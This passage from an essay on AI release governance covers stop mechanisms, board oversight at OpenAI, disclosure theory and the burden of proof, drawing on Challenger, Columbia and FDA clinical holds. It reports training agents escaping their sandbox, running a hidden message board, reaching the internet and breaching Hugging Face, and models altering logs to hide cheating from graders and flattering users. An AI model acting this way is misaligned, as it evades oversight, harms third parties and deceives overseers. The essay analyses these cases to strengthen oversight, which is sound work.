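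She also needs proof that the stop worked. If an "access revoked" message shows only that someone sent the command, it has the same flaw as the light at Three Mile Island. A better display would show whether the servers are still receiving requests from the agents. It should get that information from the servers, because an agent that can edit its own activity log could leave a false record, deliberately or by mistake. The stop should not pass through any service that the agents can change. OpenAI's Control Room at least blocks requests when it fails, and The Insider reports that the company also keeps checking for models running outside Control Room.

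A safe state is harder to define. If the engineer stops the agent halfway through an update, some servers may run the new code and others the old, and customers may lose data. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez finds that laws rarely specify what this means. The team that grants the new permission can best decide. It could require the agent to save a working version before each update, so that the engineer can restore it after a stop. If the agent can do something irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a database, no safe state exists afterwards, so a person should have to approve that action each time.

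Removing a model's abilities is sometimes quicker than working out which model is at fault. Perez recounts that Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took four more days to trace the attack to its own agents. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research runs that could execute code. The captain on the evening flight to Jakarta acted similarly when he cut power to the stabiliser motor without knowing what was moving the stabiliser.

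Reviewing every new permission would take a lot of work, and a busy company would probably stop doing it properly. A developer could limit the reviews to the changes that matter most: the first time a model can write to live systems, reach the internet, start other agents or spend money. It should also check whether any safeguards have been removed. MCAS became more dangerous partly because Boeing removed the acceleration condition, and an agent can become more dangerous in the same way if it no longer needs a person to confirm its actions.

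Tests have to resemble real use. After incidents with a model that worked for long periods on its own, OpenAI paused its internal deployment and concluded that an evaluation should match the kind and length of the tasks the model will do. The same applies to testing the people who hold the override. Boeing's tests gave pilots one problem at a time. A fair drill would start on an ordinary afternoon, set off several misleading alarms together, and measure how long the on-call engineer takes to stop all the agents. Whoever runs the drill should not tell her beforehand which permissions have changed, because she may not know in a real incident.

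## Whether those who hold the stop are told what they need to know

The engineer in that drill at least learns that something has gone wrong, while someone with the power to stop a release may never hear about the problem. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

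In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is worth doing. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she prefers. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends a project, and she approves it if their interests are close enough that his choice will probably beat doing nothing. Suppose she finds out in 20 percent of cases and he finds out in 90 percent. He then effectively makes 72 percent of the decisions (0.8 × 0.9), even though she could overrule him every time.

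In another 8 percent of cases neither of them knows enough, and in the model nothing happens. But once a company has set a launch date for an AI system, the release goes ahead unless somebody objects, so a safety committee that knows too little to object has in effect approved it.

The boss could regain control by investigating more herself, but Aghion and Tirole point out that a subordinate who expects her to overrule him has less reason to find anything out. If a safety committee second-guessed every test, engineers might run fewer of them.

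### What OpenAI's boards heard

Before 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint deployment safety board to review models before release. Most of the evidence about how companies bypassed the board comes from journalists and testimony in a lawsuit, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the matter.

The best-supported case is a 2022 test in India, where Microsoft tried out GPT-4 on Bing users without the safety board's approval. Investigations by the *Wall Street Journal* (relayed by Windows Central) and *The New Yorker* (relayed by Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*) both report this. *The New Yorker*'s reporters conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test.

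It is less clear who at OpenAI knew that the test had gone ahead. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership at the time. Tasha McCauley, a director of OpenAI, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, presents this as Altman's failure to inform the board. The criticism is fair only if he knew about the test before the meeting ended.

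According to the same summary, Altman told OpenAI's directors in the winter of 2022 that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A director who believed Altman would have had no reason to ask about the other two.

Toner also said in a May 2024 podcast interview that nobody told the directors about ChatGPT before its launch in November 2022, and that they learned of it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, gave similar evidence in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her testimony that the board expressed "extreme concern" about not being told of the launch. Zilis has children with Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, so her evidence deserves some caution, but it fits what Toner said two years earlier.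 Two later directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied to Toner that ChatGPT had started as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. This may explain why nobody thought to tell the board, but it doesn't contradict Toner's account.

Toner's broader complaint, quoted in Fortune (2024), was that the four directors who fired Altman in November 2023 had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the firing, and OpenAI published a summary. According to an earlier Fortune report (2024), the firm found that the firing resulted from a loss of trust, not concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The review therefore supports Toner's account of a breakdown of trust, but not the popular story that the board fired Altman over a dangerous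 model.

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified by video that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury*. *The New Yorker* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

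Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review, which conflicts with Murati's account. Piedmont Exedra reports that an expert witness, the law professor David Schizer, said a board would find such conduct unacceptable. But Schizer answered assuming that Musk's lawyer would prove the alleged facts.

Several people at the trial had reasons to make OpenAI look bad. Murati now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and OpenAI argued that Musk had sued mainly to undermine a rival to his own firm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the suit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission, so the verdict doesn't show who was right about one safety review.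 Before the trial, the public had only press reports, but it now has a statement under oath from the executive who says Altman misinformed her.

If Murati is right, the safety board could not have discovered the problem by reading its own files, because they cover only the cases people sent it. A company could fix this by making its publishing software block any model without a recorded decision from the board. Misreporting what the lawyers had said would then no longer let a model skip the board's review.

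### An incident that nobody hid

OpenAI's leaders also failed to anticipate the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and in this case there is no sign that anyone deliberately withheld information from them. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident shows how the warnings accumulated.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left the note "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied software packages. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, until they had a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and saw forbidden internet access.

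On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. They could see that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

A week later, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control, took the service offline, removed a password that many jobs had shared, and blocked the flaws they knew about. But the incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that the agents were communicating. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, with a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

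On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own agents.

OpenAI stopped the dangerous work in early July but then made the mistake of restarting it. The people responsible for the restart did not know a fact that colleagues had known for weeks. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the on-call staff had real authority over the test on 27 June because they were the ones who knew what the alert meant. The leaders could have overruled them only if somebody had explained the message board.

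A general warning would not have been enough for a responder to recognize the alert that mattered. The Stack relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had received a warning that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. A responder who knew this would have reason to be careful, but still couldn't tell whether a particular alert was the important one, because a test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking.

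OpenAI has since tested whether better monitoring would have helped. Its monitoring system now includes software that looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity, other models that read its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators that read the whole transcript. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through this system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

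This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident. A replay of one known attack can't show whether the system would catch an unfamiliar one, or how many false alarms staff would have to handle in an ordinary week. It also doesn't test how people respond to an alert. On 27 June the alert worked, and people investigated it and let the test continue.

In another change described in its technical report, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The company also promised to clarify who may pause work after such an alert and who approves the restart. Under these rules, the June responders would have had to show that the message board was harmless before letting the test go on.

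### When silence counts as bad news

Sometimes people know about a bad result and would rather keep quiet. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that keeping quiet usually shouldn't work if people can stay silent but can't lie.

Ten hypothetical companies have models with safety scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. Each company knows its own score, can prove it at no cost and wants to look as safe as possible. If they all stay silent, whoever holds the stop can only assume that each model has the average score, 0.55, so the companies with scores of 0.6 and above will disclose them. The remaining scores average 0.3, so the companies with 0.4 and 0.5 disclose too. For the same reason, the company with 0.3 discloses next, followed by the one with 0.2. Only the company with 0.1 gains nothing by disclosing, and whoever holds the stop can infer its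 score from its silence.

The argument depends on everyone knowing that each company has a score. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines what happens when people don't know this. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of the companies have no test result, and outsiders can't tell which half. A company with a bad result can then pass itself off as one that never ran the test.

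The stop holder has to give every silent company the same rating, *t*, and a company with a result discloses it only if it is better than *t*. Out of 100 companies, 50 are silent because they have no result, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 50*t* are silent because their result is below *t*, and their average is *t*/2. A fair rating equals the average quality of all the silent companies:

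*t* = (50 × 0.5 + 50*t* × *t*/2) / (50 + 50*t*)

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Companies with results below 0.41 stay silent. About 71 of the 100 companies say nothing, and about 21 of those are hiding a result. A company hiding a result of 0.05 gets the same rating as one hiding 0.40.

More testing lowers the cut-off below which companies can stay silent about their results, but only slowly. If *q* is the share of companies without a result, the cut-off is √*q* / (1 + √*q*). Even if only one company in a hundred has no result, those with results below about 0.09 can still stay silent.

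If the stop holder can verify whether a company ran the test, a company with a bad result can no longer pretend to have none. Companies that have no result get a rating of 0.5. Grossman and Milgrom's argument then applies to the rest, so the stop holder treats a company's silence as an admission that its result was bad.

But verification gives companies a reason not to test. Suppose the stop holder blocks any model rated below 0.4. A company that runs the test has a 40 percent chance of failing, while a company that never runs it gets a rating of 0.5 and passes. The stop holder therefore also needs the power to require the test.

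The same thing can happen inside one company. In the Thursday example, the head of product may tell the safety lead that there are no other hacking results. Perhaps nobody ran another test, or perhaps somebody started one on Monday, disliked the early results and cancelled the test halfway. The safety lead can't tell which, and it would be unfair to assume the worst of colleagues who might have been busy.

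These models assume that nobody can make a false statement, so they are of little use where someone does, as Murati alleges. They also assume that people recognise bad news when they have it, but the OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May did not know how alarming it was.

### Opening the test logs

A log can prevent concealment like Dye's. It should record each test automatically when the test starts, because a team that logs its tests afterwards can leave out the ones that went badly. It should include cancelled tests, and safety staff should be able to read it without asking the team that runs the tests.

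The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows why reviewers need to know what information exists beyond what they are sent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the internet access in May and the advice on 27 June not to stop the test. OpenAI disclosed both in its own report, but the outside investigators could not independently assess them because they fell outside those dates.

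The investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, according to Redwood Research, which praises the arrangement as a precedent. But METR (2026) describes gaps in the material they first received, which OpenAI filled in mid-August after the investigators pointed them out. A reviewer with less time or experience might have missed the gaps.

Access to a log doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it properly. After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of millions of runs for similar behaviour, which no safety lead could do in two days. Software will have to do most of the reading, and people will have to check some of the records it doesn't flag.

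The log also has to be kept where the models can't tamper with it. OpenAI's technical report says that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automatic graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents were able to read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for sensors in its security monitoring tool. A developer therefore can't assume that its models will remain unable to interfere with its monitoring.

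### Access to the model and notice of changes

Safety staff who can use the model themselves depend less on what others tell them. On Tuesday, the safety lead could send a few hundred dangerous requests through the new filter and have a rough answer by the evening, without waiting for a write-up from the engineers. Safety staff need the exact model, filter and settings that customers will get, or they might test the wrong version again.

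Direct access is less useful for broader questions, because a few days are too short to learn everything a model can do. At the Musk trial, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. She said the deployment safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the experts on such a board disagree about what a result means, more results won't necessarily resolve the disagreement.

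A notice of late changes would have been the easiest way to solve the problem in the Thursday example. After each safety test, software could record which versions of the model, filter and settings were tested, then compare them with the versions about to launch and alert the safety lead to any difference. The FAA staff who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals needed a notice like this when Boeing extended the system to low speeds.

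Engineers change things all the time, and a safety lead who gets fifty notices a day will soon stop reading them. A developer could let small changes through with a log entry and hold the launch only for changes to the model, a safeguard or the tools the model can use. Someone will occasionally put a change in the wrong category. Having the safety team write the categories would help, since the engineers who made a change are likely to think of it as minor.

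### Protection for people who speak up

If all of this fails, an employee may still know something that the stop holder doesn't. California's SB 53 protects such employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report what they know to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

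The law protects employees who report with reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" here means harm on roughly the scale used in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Employees are still protected if a reasonable belief turns out to be wrong. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported every month, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter.

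The safety lead would probably count as a protected employee. The engineers who changed the filter might not, because assessing risk isn't their job, even though they are the ones who know about the change. A more general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation, but changing a filter late doesn't necessarily break the law. An untested filter also isn't clearly a "specific and substantial" danger, since it might work.

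The EU's whistleblower rules, which now extend to breaches of the AI Act, cover more people, including contractors and former workers. But they require a breach to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the damage. The whistleblower rules may likewise not protect an employee worried about a model that the company never plans to sell.

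Updates can also arrive too late. A monthly update is reasonable for a long investigation but nearly useless to someone who objects on Tuesday to a launch on Thursday. A company could go beyond the law by sending urgent reports directly to whoever can stop the release.

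## Who must prove what when evidence is missing

Suppose the executive in charge of Thursday's launch learns from an urgent report on Wednesday that the safety team tested the old filter. Nobody has shown that the new one works or that it fails. The executive still has to decide, and the decision will probably depend on who has the burden of proof. The side with that burden must show that the release is safe, or that it is unsafe, and loses the decision if it cannot.

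Suppose the company treats a claim as proved when people are 95 percent sure of it, and everyone agrees that there is an 80 percent chance the new filter works. The launch waits if the engineers must prove that the filter works, but goes ahead if the safety lead must prove that it doesn't, because neither can meet the standard. Whenever confidence in the filter is between 5 and 95 percent, the outcome depends on who has to prove their case. More testing changes the outcome only if it moves confidence out of that range, which half-finished tests rarely do.

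### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers and managers argued for more than two hours about whether it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Most of this account comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had learned that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. After that flight, Thiokol's engineers had found jet-black grease between the two rings in some joints, which meant that gas had got past the first ring. They feared that a colder, stiffer ring would seal too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing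 a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. He had inspected the hardware from the 53°F flight himself, and he wrote in *Telecon Meeting* that this memory drove him to try to stop the launch.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended to NASA by telephone that it not launch below 53°F. The supporting data had obvious gaps. When someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He had been trying since October to get measurements of how quickly a cold ring springs back into shape. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which suggested that cold was not the cause. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he had only his inspection and some photographs to support this. The 53°F limit came from past experience, and nobody had calculated that the seals would fail below it.

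Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, rejected Thiokol's recommendation. He argued that the second ring would hold if the first did not. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a launch rule about joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one. He said that with a limit of 53°F, NASA might have to wait until April. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA wanted more data to show that temperature was a more serious concern than Thiokol had said.

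Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch until they saw nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launching. Challenger broke up 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

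Lund told the commission that NASA had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol couldn't. Boisjoly described the same reversal. The NASA managers remembered an ordinary technical discussion, and Mason said that Hardy's remark had made little difference to him. These accounts could all be true, because nobody had to bully Thiokol into agreeing. Once its managers treated inconclusive data as a reason to launch, they could accept everything the engineers said about the gaps in the data and still approve the flight.

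If Hardy meant what he said, Thiokol also effectively had a veto over the launch. To use it, its managers needed only to repeat that they did not know whether the rings would seal.

McDonald had an argument that should have won under the usual burden of proof. As he understood it, the boosters had passed their qualification tests only for temperatures between 40 and 90°F, so NASA was about to fly outside the tested range. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this was absurd, because that much propellant would barely cool even after hours of extreme cold. Mulloy also mentioned two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but they used a test device, not a real joint. The evidence for launching was therefore weak too, but nobody required NASA to prove its case.

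Mulloy reasonably complained that a space agency can't plan launches if a contractor can invent a new limit the night before each one. But the lack of a temperature rule was not evidence that the seals worked in the cold.

### The flights without damage

Thiokol's engineers had better evidence than they realised. They compared only the flights with O-ring damage, which showed no clear pattern across temperatures from 53 to 75°F. They left out the flights without damage because these seemed irrelevant to the effect of temperature. The University of Waterloo uses the case to warn statistics students about judging a trend from part of the data.

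In 1989, the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley put the missing flights back. They had records for 23 launches before Challenger, and on seven of these, heat had damaged O-rings in the joints between segments. All four launches below 65°F had this damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four cold launches would be among the seven with damage is about 0.4 percent, because there are 8,855 ways to pick four launches out of 23 and only 35 of them consist entirely of launches with damage.

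Dalal and his colleagues used logistic regression to fit a curve relating the probability of damage to the temperature, and combined it with estimates of how often damage would lead to disaster. At 31°F, the temperature they used for Challenger's launch, they put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13 percent or more. They estimated that waiting until it was 60°F would have reduced that probability to about 2 percent.

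These figures are uncertain because the statisticians had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight, and they already knew how the launch had ended. But when they allowed for the uncertainty, their average estimate at 31°F was still at least 16 percent, so doubt about the exact figure did not make the launch look safe.

A 13 percent risk of killing the crew was too high when NASA could have waited for warmer weather. But at that risk, Challenger still had up to an 87 percent chance of avoiding this failure, so even a perfect analysis would not have let Boisjoly prove that the joints would fail. It would have helped him only if the managers had asked how likely a disaster was, and NASA did not usually ask. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes the agency's former head of reliability as saying "Statistics don't count for anything" and describes NASA's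 resistance to this kind of risk analysis.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

About 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, a piece of foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the impact on film the next day but couldn't tell whether it had damaged the wing. They wanted the Defense Department to photograph the shuttle in orbit, but they needed evidence of danger before they could get the photographs.

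People at NASA and its main shuttle contractor made three attempts to get these pictures. One manager had begun asking the military for help when Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the request cancelled. She had asked colleagues whether anyone needed the images and found no one with a formal requirement for them. The engineers studying the foam strike wanted them, but had asked through their own department instead of the channel she was checking.

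The board that investigated the accident pointed out that the engineers had to show that the wing might be badly damaged to establish a requirement for pictures, but needed the pictures to show this. They instead used a computer model called Crater, which earlier engineers had calibrated with far smaller pieces of debris. Its results suggested that the foam could have gone through the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers believed that the model overestimated the damage. They told managers that they expected no threat to the crew, although they were very uncertain, and the managers took this as reassurance. On 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the wing as Columbia returned to Earth.

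Ham and other managers also doubted that anyone could do much about serious damage. But the board concluded that NASA might have been able to send another shuttle to rescue the crew if it had discovered the damage early, though this would have been difficult and risky. The pictures might not have been clear enough to show the hole, but asking for them would have been a small step compared with calling off a launch.

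It therefore makes sense to require much less evidence for a test than for a stop. In the Thursday example, the safety lead shouldn't have to show that the new filter is faulty before the engineers let anyone test it. Columbia's engineers needed permission to look for damage to the shuttle. NASA's later technical authorities can at least insist on a requirement without a project manager's permission.

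### The clinical hold

US drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company. Before it can test a new drug on people, it has to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. Under 21 CFR 312.42, the FDA can then impose a clinical hold, an order that delays or suspends the trial, if participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also impose one because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, even if officials don't suspect that the drug is harmful.

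Unless participants are in immediate and serious danger, FDA officials first try to resolve the problem with the company. If this fails, they can order a hold by telephone, but they must identify the trials it covers and briefly explain why. They then have up to 30 days to send a written explanation. Once the company has answered every point and asked for the hold to end, the FDA has 30 days to lift it or give reasons for keeping it. The trial can't restart just because the FDA misses this deadline. A company that disagrees with the reasons can ask for reconsideration.

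During an FDA clinical hold, no new participants may receive the drug. Those already taking it should stop, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety. The US government could have used a similar exception in June 2026 to let cyber-defenders keep using Mythos 5.

A company may normally begin a clinical trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency imposes a hold. This rule requires the company to supply the information and officials to review it promptly. An AI developer could give its safety committee a similar deadline for most releases. If the developer plans to publish a model's weights, it would be safer to wait for the committee's decision even after the deadline passes.

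Under this rule, the safety lead could stop Thursday's launch by writing that the file contains no test of the current filter. But the FDA has had decades to work out what a complete file contains. AI developers don't yet agree on which tests a model needs, so a safety lead could more easily keep finding new gaps, as Mulloy accused Thiokol of doing.

### What "cannot rule out" has triggered

AI developers have adopted a similar rule for some dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the stronger protections its policy called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

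Anthropic responded to this finding with safeguards instead of halting the release. It added classifiers to block a narrow range of weapons-related requests, along with more than 100 security measures that made the weights harder to steal, and customers got the model the same day.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could do tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology. It trained the model to refuse more requests and monitored its use for signs of biological threats. By December, Bloomberg Government was reporting that OpenAI planned as though its new models could pose a High risk, with layers of protection to reduce that risk. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its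 safeguards for such models include trained refusals, classifiers and after-the-fact searches for misuse.

A precautionary High rating places a fairly small burden on the developer, who can usually add safeguards and still launch. A Critical rating is a greater burden because it also affects development. OpenAI faced this choice with Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that after several days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

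In response to that finding, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Eleven days later, many training and testing jobs had yet to move into more secure environments. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work first, which was sensible because a halt that also stops safety tests could leave the safety questions unresolved indefinitely.

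OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. The company gave the July break-in at Hugging Face as another reason for these pauses, so the Astra finding doesn't fully explain them.

OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. If it had waited for proof, it would have kept using Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. The extra caution was justified here, but one case doesn't show that precautionary ratings are usually right.

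OpenAI decided that it could release Astra, but because of the confirmed rating, it would initially give the advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. To support this decision, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to get round its refusals, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated hacking exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra still didn't refuse 8.5 percent of requests in the refusal tests, so OpenAI's argument also depended on its classifiers, its monitoring and the limits on who could use what.

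### Proof before training continues

By late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had proposed that developers should need structured written arguments for safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, even when the model had not set off a capability warning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, though OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" because AI models behave less predictably than aircraft or nuclear plants.

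The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, so they would not have applied to Thursday's launch. They recommend blocking further training once a model's test awareness, its tendency to recognise that it is being tested, reaches a set level. They also suggest storing the agents' records where nobody can edit them. A summary of the guidelines in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* mentions written dissents and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Mowshowitz would add the board and members of the technical staff, since otherwise a few senior managers could all make the same mistake.

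On 18 November, OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases to go with its stage-by-stage reviews. The company acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. They also give a developer a reason to finish its tests early, since an unfinished test now delays the people who want to go ahead.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. According to InfoCom, every company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time its models were about to pass an agreed capability limit. At the first limit, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the requirement.

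It also depends on knowing when a model is about to reach a limit. OpenAI prefers a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore avoid the burden by choosing a measure that puts its model just below the limit.

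### The GPT-4o update

Capability thresholds don't help with a fault that nobody has set a threshold for. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update drew on new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who were given it seemed to like it.

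Some of the expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them too readily, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

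ChatGPT users soon noticed that the model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI found that the model could also validate people's doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI publicly called the launch the wrong decision. It concluded that several changes had each looked helpful alone but together had weakened the part of the training that limited sycophancy.

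The favourable results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The standard tests had not measured flattery, and the user trial may even have rewarded it, since people often enjoy praise. Boisjoly had faced a similar demand for numbers when he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". OpenAI's testers had no figures to support their worry, but nobody had figures showing that it was unfounded.

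OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence came from indirect measurements or qualitative signals and user trials looked good. It didn't say how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy. A short hold would be a reasonable response. The company could have spent a few days asking the testers for examples and turning these into a test. The delay would have done little harm because the older model was still available.

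OpenAI later decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done badly on tests of its honesty, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes, so the decision doesn't show whether a few uneasy experts could now stop a launch when all the metrics looked good.

### Whether this burden stops everything

The usual objection to requiring developers to prove an AI model safe is that nobody can do so. A model can receive more different requests than anyone could test, and users will find uses that its developer never imagined. Someone who wants to block a release can always ask for one more test. The developer will therefore never release anything, the objection goes, and the people whom the model would have helped will go without it.

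Industries that put the burden of proof on the developer don't demand certainty. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". The nuclear and aviation industries use safety cases and still build reactors and fly aircraft. The FDA allows companies to give people new drugs before anyone knows whether they are safe for general sale, because a first trial may involve only a few dozen volunteers, small doses and close monitoring. The company has to supply adequate evidence for that trial, not for every later use of the drug.

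A stated use makes the burden of proof manageable because people can divide that burden into claims and check each one. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes how Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deceptive AI, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developer. Apollo will examine four claims: training did not reward such behaviour, demanding tests did not bring it out, models have not tried it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo might find strong evidence for one claim and very little for another, which would show OpenAI what to work on. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but complains that the evaluators lack the employee-level access that Altman promised.

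A list of claims can also create false confidence, because it may omit the danger that matters. Mowshowitz doubts that completing every safeguard on OpenAI's list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. OpenAI reports in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that its tests had missed the failures that led it to pause internal use of its long-running model. A safety case based on those tests would have looked stronger than it was. Developers therefore have a reason to begin with a narrow use that they can interrupt, then widen it as evidence accumulates.

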